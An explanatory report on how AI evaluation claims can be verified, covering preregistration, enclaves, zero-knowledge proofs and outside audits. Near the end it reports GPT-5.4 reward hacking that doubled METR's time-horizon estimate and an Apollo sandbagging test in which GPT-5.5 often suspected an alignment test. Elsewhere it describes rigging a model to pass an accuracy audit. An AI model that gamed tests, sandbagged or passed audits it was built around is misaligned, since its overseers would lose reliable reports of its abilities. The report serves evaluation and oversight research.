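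Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions and answers private but publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This makes sense for a test set still in use, but readers have to trust the evaluator about the questions. Once a set is retired, the evaluator could publish a random half and keep the rest sealed. If a later model does much better on the published half, it was probably trained on the answers.

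## Can the method and pass mark be fixed before the results?

A sealed test set keeps developers from seeing the answers, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing. A person who does so after seeing the results can often choose the verdict. Preregistration prevents this by recording the method, metric and pass mark before anyone has seen the results.

Suppose the lender's 2,000 test loans include 180 defaults. The model catches 110 of the defaulters and wrongly flags 110 good borrowers, so it makes 180 errors and is 91% accurate. The same answers pass or fail depending on the rule:

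| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 90% | 91% | Pass |
| Higher accuracy than labelling everybody "no default" | 91% against 91% | Fail |
| Recall of at least 70% | 61% | Fail |
| Accuracy of at least 92% | 91% | Fail |
| The same, leaving out 100 loans with incomplete files, 40 of which the model got wrong | 92.6% | Pass |

A lender could defend any of these rules, so a reader who sees only the reported one can't tell whether the lender picked it because the model passed.

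Comparisons between models have the same problem. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) had two models find pairs of related names in 498 documents, then kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the answer key. They measured how much worse each model did when the two names were in different sentences. With the original key, this gap was 3.1 points larger for one model than for the other. With a corrected key, the order reversed, though the new difference of 0.5 points could be chance. The study found 13 such reversals, ten of which came from how the scorer set the cut-off for counting an output as a "yes".

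### What the plan has to fix

A plan should be specific enough that two strangers would reach the same verdict from the same answers. The lender's might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The last version from the training run, identified by its hash |
| Data | All 2,000 loans in the sealed test set |
| Settings | A predicted risk above 30% counts as "default" |
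| Metric | Recall and accuracy, with a missing prediction counted as wrong |
| Exclusions | None |
| Failed runs | One rerun with identical settings |
| Pass mark | Recall of at least 70% and accuracy of at least 90% |

For a language model, the settings include the exact prompt, the temperature and any tools. The plan also has to define a valid answer and set how many invalid answers would disqualify the model.

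The rule for choosing which version of a program to keep is easy to overlook. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) re-examined 12 programs that look for unusual structures, such as odd molecules. The benchmark's software saved versions of each program during training and kept whichever scored highest on the test. This raised the average score by 5.12 points compared with using the final version, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect result scores 100.

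Researchers often have to change a plan, for instance when software crashes. They should add each change as a dated amendment, as in a prediction log. Lu and Yan logged 50 amendments in eight days, and Lu and colleagues logged 147. What the researchers knew when they made each change matters more than the number of changes. Lu and Yan gave a reason for every amendment and, from the first evening on, recorded which test results they already had. One amendment made a criterion stricter after they had seen pilot results. They also reported failing a criterion that required tuned settings to beat the default ones by at least 2 points, when the difference was 1.53.

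A fixed pass mark is most useful when a result is close or mixed. *LuthorSQL*, the paper on database queries, tested whether a small local model could save money by answering the easier questions and sending only the rest to Claude Opus 5.5. In the first registered run, this setup saved 29.9% of the cost when the plan required 30%, and 12.3% of the time when the plan required 25%. The lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy was −2.6 points, when the plan required −2.5 or better. Without a plan, the team could have rounded the cost saving up to 30% and left out the time saving.

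### Registering before the model exists

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, and they can reword a prompt and rerun it in minutes. This makes it easy to try analyses until one gives a wanted result, which is called p-hacking. Ordinary preregistration is weak protection here because, as in Panossian's experiment, nobody can rule out secret trial runs before the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that nobody has released yet:

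1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. The researcher registers them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it.

They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled each of 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The people keeping the diaries had not been put on a diet, and the second day was lower about half the time.

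The researchers then played a dishonest colleague who wanted to find AI-written reviews or a diet that works. They wrote 11 configurations, including a plain prompt, prompts with leading hints or worked examples, a very high temperature, and batches of ten items. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

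The researchers first tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the whole procedure on AsPredicted, a website for research plans. They then ran it on six models released between 31 March and 27 May. The table combines all 20 models, and the figures in its first row were counted from the published results.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
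| Models with at least one successful hack | 12 of 19 with usable answers | 15 of 18 with usable answers |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |

A researcher free to search would therefore have got the wanted result on most of the models, but one who had to commit to a hack one release earlier would usually have failed. In the registered test, seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration. Six failed on Grok 4.20, the first model after registration, and the one that still worked used the high temperature. The plan hadn't listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models, but this omission doesn't change the conclusion, because five hacks had worked on GPT 5.3 and all of them failed on Grok 4.20.

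The threshold for a hack was low. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test on 100 diary pairs would require 59%, and only two of the 44 diary hacks reached that, so many of the others may have been noise. About 24% of all usable diary results crossed the 53% mark, and diary hacks crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, so searching for a good configuration gave the researcher almost no advantage on the diaries. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some review hacks exploited a weakness several models share.

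Registering the configuration with the highest score, or the one that had worked most often so far, helped only a little, and these hacks still failed at least 60% of the time. When only one company's models were eligible, at least half of the hacks failed, though these samples were small. The protocol also didn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

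Using a newer model without registering a plan would not give the same protection, because at least one configuration worked on four of the six later models. As with timestamps, a researcher could register many plans and reveal only the successful one. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and some other registries eventually make every plan public, but neither measure helps if the researcher spreads the plans across several registries under different names.

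The protocol suits outside evaluators best for performance claims. A company's staff can use its model long before the public release, so a plan they register the day before release would prove little. An outside evaluator can register the prompts and pass mark before the company grants access.

### Which came first?

A reader needs dates for both the plan and the results to confirm that the plan came first. A trusted timestamp can date the plan, but the date of the first result usually comes from the researcher's own logs. The next-model protocol solves this with a public release date, which most studies don't have.

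Lu and Yan registered hashes of their study files four times with the Open Science Framework, a public research registry. They made the first registration on 13 October 2026, a day after writing the plan. Some runs had already started, but Lu and Yan report that they hadn't yet looked at the averages their criteria depended on. Anyone can check that the published plan matches the registered hash, but the hash doesn't show what the researchers had looked at by then. They had only private records for eight follow-up studies, so they describe those studies as specified in advance, not preregistered.

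Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used Bitcoin timestamps to date the study's plans. For four steps, the Bitcoin block came before the first results, but for three it came 5 to 22 minutes after them. Gracia may well have written those three plans before the results, since Bitcoin timestamps are slow and imprecise, but readers have to rely on Gracia's logs for the order. Adding a token from a timestamp authority, as Panossian did, would have avoided the wait for a Bitcoin block.

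Timestamps don't support one of Gracia's main results either. The registered rule for finding uncorrected errors in a legal dataset got 24 of 30 test cases right. Gracia changed the rule without timestamping the new version, which got all 30 new cases right. Gracia discloses that the study's figure of 95.5% of errors still uncorrected depends on this second rule.

The *LuthorSQL* team kept its hashed plans in a private repository, so only the team can vouch for the times. Some results came as little as three minutes after their plans. For one run, the team first saved the plan together with the results, so there is no proof that the plan came first. This matters little, because the run narrowly missed its cost target, and a team that invented its pass marks afterwards would be unlikely to have chosen ones it failed.

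Researchers can timestamp a plan before an experiment and still not follow it. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained sixty small systems, each built from four linked calls to a language model, to test whether hiding part of the task from each call improved performance. An independent archive stored the plan on 11 September 2026, before the experiment generated its random seeds. The plan prohibited final evaluations until all sixty systems had finished training. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last system finished training.

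After seeing results, Marincat corrected an expected number of test items from 1,224 to 2,448. The frozen scoring program already used 2,448, so no score changed. Early access to results could have tempted Marincat to stop early or change the analysis, though Marincat reports doing neither. This access probably didn't create the main finding, because the plan required an advantage of 20 percentage points in nearly all of the 12 matched pairs, and the smallest advantage was 39 points.

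### Who preregisters evaluations?

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST asked for comments until 31 March and intends the practices it describes to be voluntary. According to the developer of PRML, a format for registering tests, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

The database that Reuel and colleagues built has a field for a link to a benchmark's preregistration, and the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This doesn't prove that nobody preregisters, because the researchers deliberately left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, and the field describes benchmarks, whereas the papers above registered individual experiments.

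PRML is an attempt to make such plans easy to check, described here from its developer's funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support projects. Before a test, the evaluator fills in a file with nine fields. The software hashes the file, gets a timestamp from an independent authority, and can record the hash in a public transparency log. After the test, anyone can run an offline checker that returns "PASS", "FAIL" or "TAMPERED".

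The developer claims that PRML proves the pass mark was set before the results, but concedes that it can't yet link the file to evidence from the test run. PRML therefore can't rule out a secret trial run. The largest item in the project's $30,000 budget is $13,000 for building that link.

By late August 2026 the project had no paying customer and no outside funding. The developer has promised to stop expanding it unless, by 1 February 2027, somebody requires a PRML record, pays for work that uses one, or builds the format into a testing framework. The page originally set a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a framework. The developer disclosed that the new deadline is later and the new test is easier to pass, but said an internal record already contained both changes. Readers can't check that record, which is the problem PRML is meant to solve.

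An assurance firm told PRML's developer that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. The developer calls this the best objection so far, and it is a strong one. If the firm and its client both hold a copy of the plan, neither can change it without the other noticing, so the client has little need for another record. An investor or regulator has less protection, because the firm and the client could agree to relax the pass mark and replace both copies. A timestamp would expose that, but the firm could timestamp its existing plan without adopting a new format. PRML's main advantage would be that software could check plans from many firms in the same way.

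A timestamp is also of little use to outsiders who never see the plan. A Singapore programme asks companies to publish their pass marks. The developer read all 29 of its published case studies and counted three in which readers could work out the rule for passing, and only one that gave a number.

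## Can a model be tested when both it and the questions are secret?

An evaluator with a sealed test set and a registered pass mark still has to bring the questions and the model together on one computer. Sending the questions to the company exposes them, as with ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. Handing over the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) gives the evaluator a copy of a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

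In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other has reason to hide. Evaluators may want to know exactly which version of a model they are testing, or to test one without its safety training, and developers may not want to provide either. Evaluators may also want to hide their scoring method, since a developer who knows it can train the model to score well. They conclude that existing arrangements rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

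Two technologies could help. The developer can send its model, and the tester its questions, to a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where neither side can see the other's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test on its own machines and proves the score without revealing the model, but it sees the questions.

### Inside a secure enclave

An enclave starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an evaluator and a developer can build on them.

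1. **Memory encryption.** Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. Someone who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.
2. **Measurement.** Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the application.
3. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report containing these hashes, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. The report also includes a random number from the user, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and a new public key for sending data to that enclave.
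4. **Reproducible builds.** A hash shows that the software is some fixed program, but not what the program does. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can compile it and compare the hashes.
5. **Release after verification.** The developer and the evaluator each check the report, and send the model and the questions only if every hash matches.

The two sides still have to trust the manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is usually secret. They also need to inspect the program, because an enclave that allowed remote logins could produce a valid report, and an administrator could then log in and change the code.

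Large models need GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and some GPUs protect data more fully than others. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it doesn't encrypt the GPU's memory or the direct links between H100s. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the GPUs release their session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

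### A prototype audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that uses enclaves both for the test and for the service that customers use afterwards. The developer uploads an encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, questions and code. This statement goes into a transparency log. A second enclave then serves the model to customers, but only if the model's hash matches the logged one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. For example, a lender's customers could confirm that the audited model had assessed them.

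The researchers tried the method on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs).

| | Enclave | CPU, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

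The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference (inference means running a trained model). The first figure matches the table, but 21.7 is the cost of an ordinary CPU relative to a GPU, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times.

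Because of memory limits, they also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy. Their protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two perform equally well, so an investor would need to know whether the lender uses the compressed model or the original.

### Google's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The model ran in Google's cloud on one H100 GPU attached to an Intel processor with encrypted memory.

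The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset). In the new procedure, one side starts the enclave, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the attestation and upload their material. Each reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs the code only after both approve it.

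Either side may want to hide parts of its code, so the designers added a way to approve code without reading all of it. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A developer could therefore hide how it combines standard operations but could not use the hidden code to copy the questions out.

The first evaluator was AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second private set, on harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft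 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety. The report's figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not the pilot itself. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

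They also disclose three gaps in the protection:

- Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that nobody could inspect or put on the agreed list. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted this.
- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Its source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process.
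- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more here than in an ordinary cloud service. An enclave is supposed to protect a customer unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, the cloud operator and the model's developer were both part of Google, and the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from the developer. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than the report's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies.

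### What goes wrong in practice

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* shows how an enclave can fail even when its attestation is valid. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) WhatsApp's owner, Meta, wanted to summarise users' encrypted messages with AI without being able to read them. Before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Four of the problems it describes could also affect a model test:

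| Problem | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded settings after the measurement | Use a setting to load code that copies every message | Restrict the characters allowed and check for dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | Invent a device that reads protected memory | Check the tables' signatures during start-up |
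| Users' software believed the firmware's own statement of its security updates | Run old firmware with known weaknesses | Check the statement against the chip maker's certificate |
| Attestation reports contained nothing new from the user | Steal one report and its keys, then impersonate the enclave indefinitely | Include a fresh random number from each connection |

In a model test, the first two faults would let a dishonest operator copy the questions while both sides saw a valid report. Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits considers the problems implementation errors rather than flaws in the idea of an enclave, but expects other systems to repeat them. It also found that outsiders still had trouble reproducing the enclave's software.

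SecurityWeek reports that in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can run AI software without any protection and still present a valid report. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that runs the data centre. It would therefore be safer to rent the enclave from a company independent of both the developer and the evaluator.

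### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a chip maker. A lender could use one to prove that its model labels at least 1,820 of an auditor's 2,000 loans correctly. The lender first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then runs the model on the loans and computes a proof. The auditor checks the proof using the commitment, the loans and the correct labels. The auditor learns that the committed model met the threshold, but nothing else about its weights.

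The auditor can check a model's calculation without repeating it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main technique, called sumcheck. A neural network mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Sumcheck lets a prover convince the auditor that such a sum is right.

Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4 and claims they add up to 14. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y produces these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

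1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 8 − 2x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = −2. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = −2 + 2y, and the checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = −2.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and calculates h(7) = 12. The prover opens the commitment at that one point, proving that f(5, 7) is indeed 12.

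A prover who claimed a total of 15 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a randomly chosen x. The prover would then have to send another false line in step 2, and the commitment would expose it in step 3. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, add steps that hide the intermediate values, and use lookup tables for operations that aren't simple arithmetic.

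### Cost and model size

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing it. Xia and colleagues explain that the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the model's calculation. It also has to use exact arithmetic, while AI chips get their speed from low-precision arithmetic.

The largest model in these tests is Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic and several academic partners proved its outputs with FlashProve, announced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proof takes far less computation than its total size suggests. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, worked on a proof of a model's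 score on an auditor's data, which is the closest of these to proving a performance claim. The table compares these systems with the earlier zkLLM. Each ran on a single GPU, but the GPUs differed.

| System | Largest model | Tokens proved per second | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Slow |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 3.9 | The time covers only the main operations |
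| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion used per token) | 110 | Handles 1,024 tokens at a time |

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of its layers, but tried this only once. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

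*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

At these speeds, a test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would take about 26 hours on one GPU and produce 188 gigabytes of proofs. This is practical for an occasional audit. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, which is enough for an answer such as "B". Long written answers are harder to check, and FlashProve doesn't cover the random sampling that models usually use to generate text.

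The proofs also apply to a slightly different model, because FlashProve and Sable both replace the usual arithmetic with whole-number versions, which can change the output. Solberg reports that the most likely next token changed at 7–9% of positions for FlashProve and about 14% for Sable. The effect on test scores may be much smaller, since Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But a certified score describes the product only if customers get the whole-number version too.

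If they do, the same technology can show customers that they are using the audited model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from the research group FAR.AI, says that proving which version is running is technically tractable and commercially useful.

### Certified at 99%, accurate below 30%

A mathematically sound proof can still certify a bad model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues produced models that scored above 99% on the audit data but below 30% on new cases of the same kind.

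In one example, an insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer sees the audit claims before it commits to a model. It trains the model on those claims with the correct decisions, along with many nearly identical claims labelled "deny". The model learns to decide the audit claims correctly and to deny almost everything else. Requiring proof of correct training wouldn't help, because the insurer trained the model correctly on data it had rigged.

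Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the attack either. The researchers added copies of the audit cases to the training data until standard statistical tests showed no difference between the two. In some experiments the attack worked even when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data.

Most of the experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on six public datasets. The results for neural networks are preliminary, so the 70-point gap may not be typical of language models. But the weakness is general, because these proofs establish only that a particular model passes on particular data. The commitment prevents the developer from changing the model after the audit, but the developer can still design it around the audit data beforehand.

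Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were clearly vulnerable. The papers on the other three didn't give enough detail to be sure, but suggested using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The researchers stress that the earlier schemes do prove what they set out to prove, but this is less than an auditor needs.

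### Commit first, then draw the questions

The remedy is to change the order:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws new cases at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves how the committed model performs on those cases.

The developer cannot fit the model to the audit data, because the model is fixed before anyone draws the data. Liang and colleagues use the same order, and their auditor also sets the metric and the acceptable range of scores before the commitment.

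The number of cases determines how much a pass guarantees. Suppose the lender claims an error rate of at most t, and the auditor passes the model if its measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. With n cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of failing a model that meets the claim to 2 exp(−2nδ²), and likewise the chance of passing one whose true error is above t + 2δ. The table applies this to the lender's claim of 91% accuracy, with a chance of at most 0.1% for each mistake.

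| New loans | Margin δ | Measured accuracy needed to pass | True accuracy guaranteed by a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.4 points | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 89% | 87% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 90% | 89% |

The developer sees the cases and could fit its next model to them, so the auditor needs a new set for every audit. A lender has new loans every month, although it must wait to find out which ones default. New exam questions for a language model are expensive to write. An enclave keeps the questions secret, so the evaluator can use them again, although each published score still reveals a little about them.

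An enclave can't rule out that a model trained on the test questions if they were already public. Schnabl and colleagues used public benchmarks for their prototype, which was reasonable for measuring costs. But if Llama 3.1 had trained on the answers, the enclave would still have signed the inflated score.

Luck and colleagues also assume that the auditor doesn't leak the cases early, which the proof couldn't reveal.

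## What does an outside auditor check, and how independent is the auditor?

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computer calculated a score correctly, but not whether the test cases suit the claim, whether the successes were genuine, or how many failed attempts the developer left out. Checking these things requires a person with access to the company's records. Investors and customers rarely have that access, so they rely on an outside auditor, whose report depends on what the company let the auditor see and publish.

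### Four kinds of audit work

The table lists the main kinds of audit work, from the least assurance to the most.

| Work | Access needed | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from stored outputs | Every prediction and outcome, and the scoring rules | Wrong arithmetic, dropped cases, the wrong metric | Invented outputs, leakage |
| Rerun the model on the same test | The model or a connection to it, the test inputs, the settings | Altered outputs, a different model version | Leakage |
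| Test the model on fresh data | The model, and cases its developers have never seen | Leakage, tuning to the old test | Weak spots with few cases |
| Examine how the result came about | Logs, code, training data, staff | Unreported attempts, a pass mark changed afterwards | Runs that nobody recorded |

An auditor could recompute the lender's 91% accuracy in seconds from a file of 2,000 predictions and outcomes. Checking the outcomes against repayment records takes longer, so the auditor might check only a sample. If a share q of the outcomes is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is about (1 − q)ⁿ. For 100 outcomes, that falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3%. An auditor who finds no mistakes among 100 can be fairly confident that no more than about 60 of the 2,000 are wrong, which could still change the accuracy by 3 points. Checking 300 outcomes would lower that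 to about 1 point.

If the lender's model always gives the same answer for the same loan, a rerun should match the stored predictions exactly. A language model's answers usually vary between runs. Suppose the answers vary on 200 of the loans, and the model gets each of those right half the time. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 10. Two runs of the same model will usually be within 20 correct answers, or 1 percentage point, of each other.

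On 2,000 fresh loans, the score could easily change by 1.8 points by chance, because the loans are different. A larger fall suggests leakage or tuning to the old test, but the new loans may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

A good average can also hide a weak spot. The lender's model would still be 91% accurate if it got 1,760 of 1,900 ordinary borrowers right but only 60 of 100 farmers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulates a model that answers most science questions well but chemistry questions poorly, especially at higher levels of education. Audits with a fixed plan often missed this weakness and passed the model. The pass was correct for those particular tests, but readers could take it to mean that the model had no weak spots. The paper's alternative lets an auditor choose the next questions based on earlier answers and stop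 at any time without invalidating the statistics.

To find out how the lender arrived at its figure, an auditor has to read the logs and code and talk to the people who ran the tests. Attempts that nobody recorded are the hardest to find. Financial auditors ask the bank for a company's balance rather than relying on the company's own statement. An auditor could similarly compare the lender's list of test runs with its cloud provider's bills. If the listed runs account for only 60% of the billed computing time, the lender should be able to explain the rest.

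### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage works at AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in Google's double-blind pilot. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits.

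At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system, while at the higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for developers of leading models. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

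The levels are meant for safety and security claims and correspond only loosely to the four kinds of work in the table. An auditor who recomputes a score from files the lender selected trusts the lender throughout. To look for unreported attempts, the auditor needs the deeper access of AAL-2, but a lender that kept a secret second set of logs could still deceive the auditor.

### Why honest tests disagree

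An auditor who reruns a test may get a different score even if nobody cheated. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI explains that the score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and retries failed steps. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts.

The right test set-up depends on the claim. To measure a model's best performance, an evaluator should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user would reasonably use. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, the evaluator should give the attacker the tools and budget that a real one would have. A developer and an auditor can therefore publish different scores for the same model and both be right, provided they say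 what each score measures.

Budgets need the same care. In the British hacking test, performance was still rising at the largest budget, 100 million tokens, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average, which some attackers would pay.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding software. This could favour OpenAI in comparisons with other companies' models. But a higher score isn't always in a developer's interest, since strong hacking skills may lead to restrictions on a model.

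The guidance lists five problems that can distort a score: reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the task), refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores could block its release. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of these cases, and in none of the control cases, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo could report this only because OpenAI gave it access to the reasoning as well as the answers.

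### Thirteen hours or six

Such checks can change a result substantially. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours with the successes that came from reward hacking and about 6 without them. A rerun would probably have given about 13 hours again, because the model could have exploited the same loopholes. Somebody had to look at how the model completed the tasks to find the error.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a shortcut is cheating, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much this changed the result.

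### Faults in the audit itself

Auditors can make mistakes that readers have no way of seeing in the published numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the errors in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two open models and 200 questions per benchmark. They edited the questions to see whether scores changed when they should. New formatting or wording shouldn't affect a score, while reversing the meaning often should. They found five kinds of failure:

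| Failure | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The edit never reached the model | The program stored new answer labels in a place the scoring program didn't read |
| The program couldn't read the answers | It recognised only 44% of one model's answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark and marked the rest wrong |
| The scoring broke the benchmark's rules | It treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one |
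| The margin of error ignored pairing | Resampling the original and edited questions separately made the margin too wide |
| The metric didn't suit the benchmark | It rewarded changed answers on a bias test where a fair model's answers should stay the same |

The audit's main metric was the ratio

R = M / max(F, W, 0.01)

where M, F and W are the average changes in score after edits to the meaning, format and wording. Suppose M is 0.05 and the larger of F and W is 0.10, so R is 0.5. If a bug keeps the format and wording edits from reaching the model, F and W fall to zero and R rises to 5. The model then appears to respond mainly to meaning, although nothing about it has changed.

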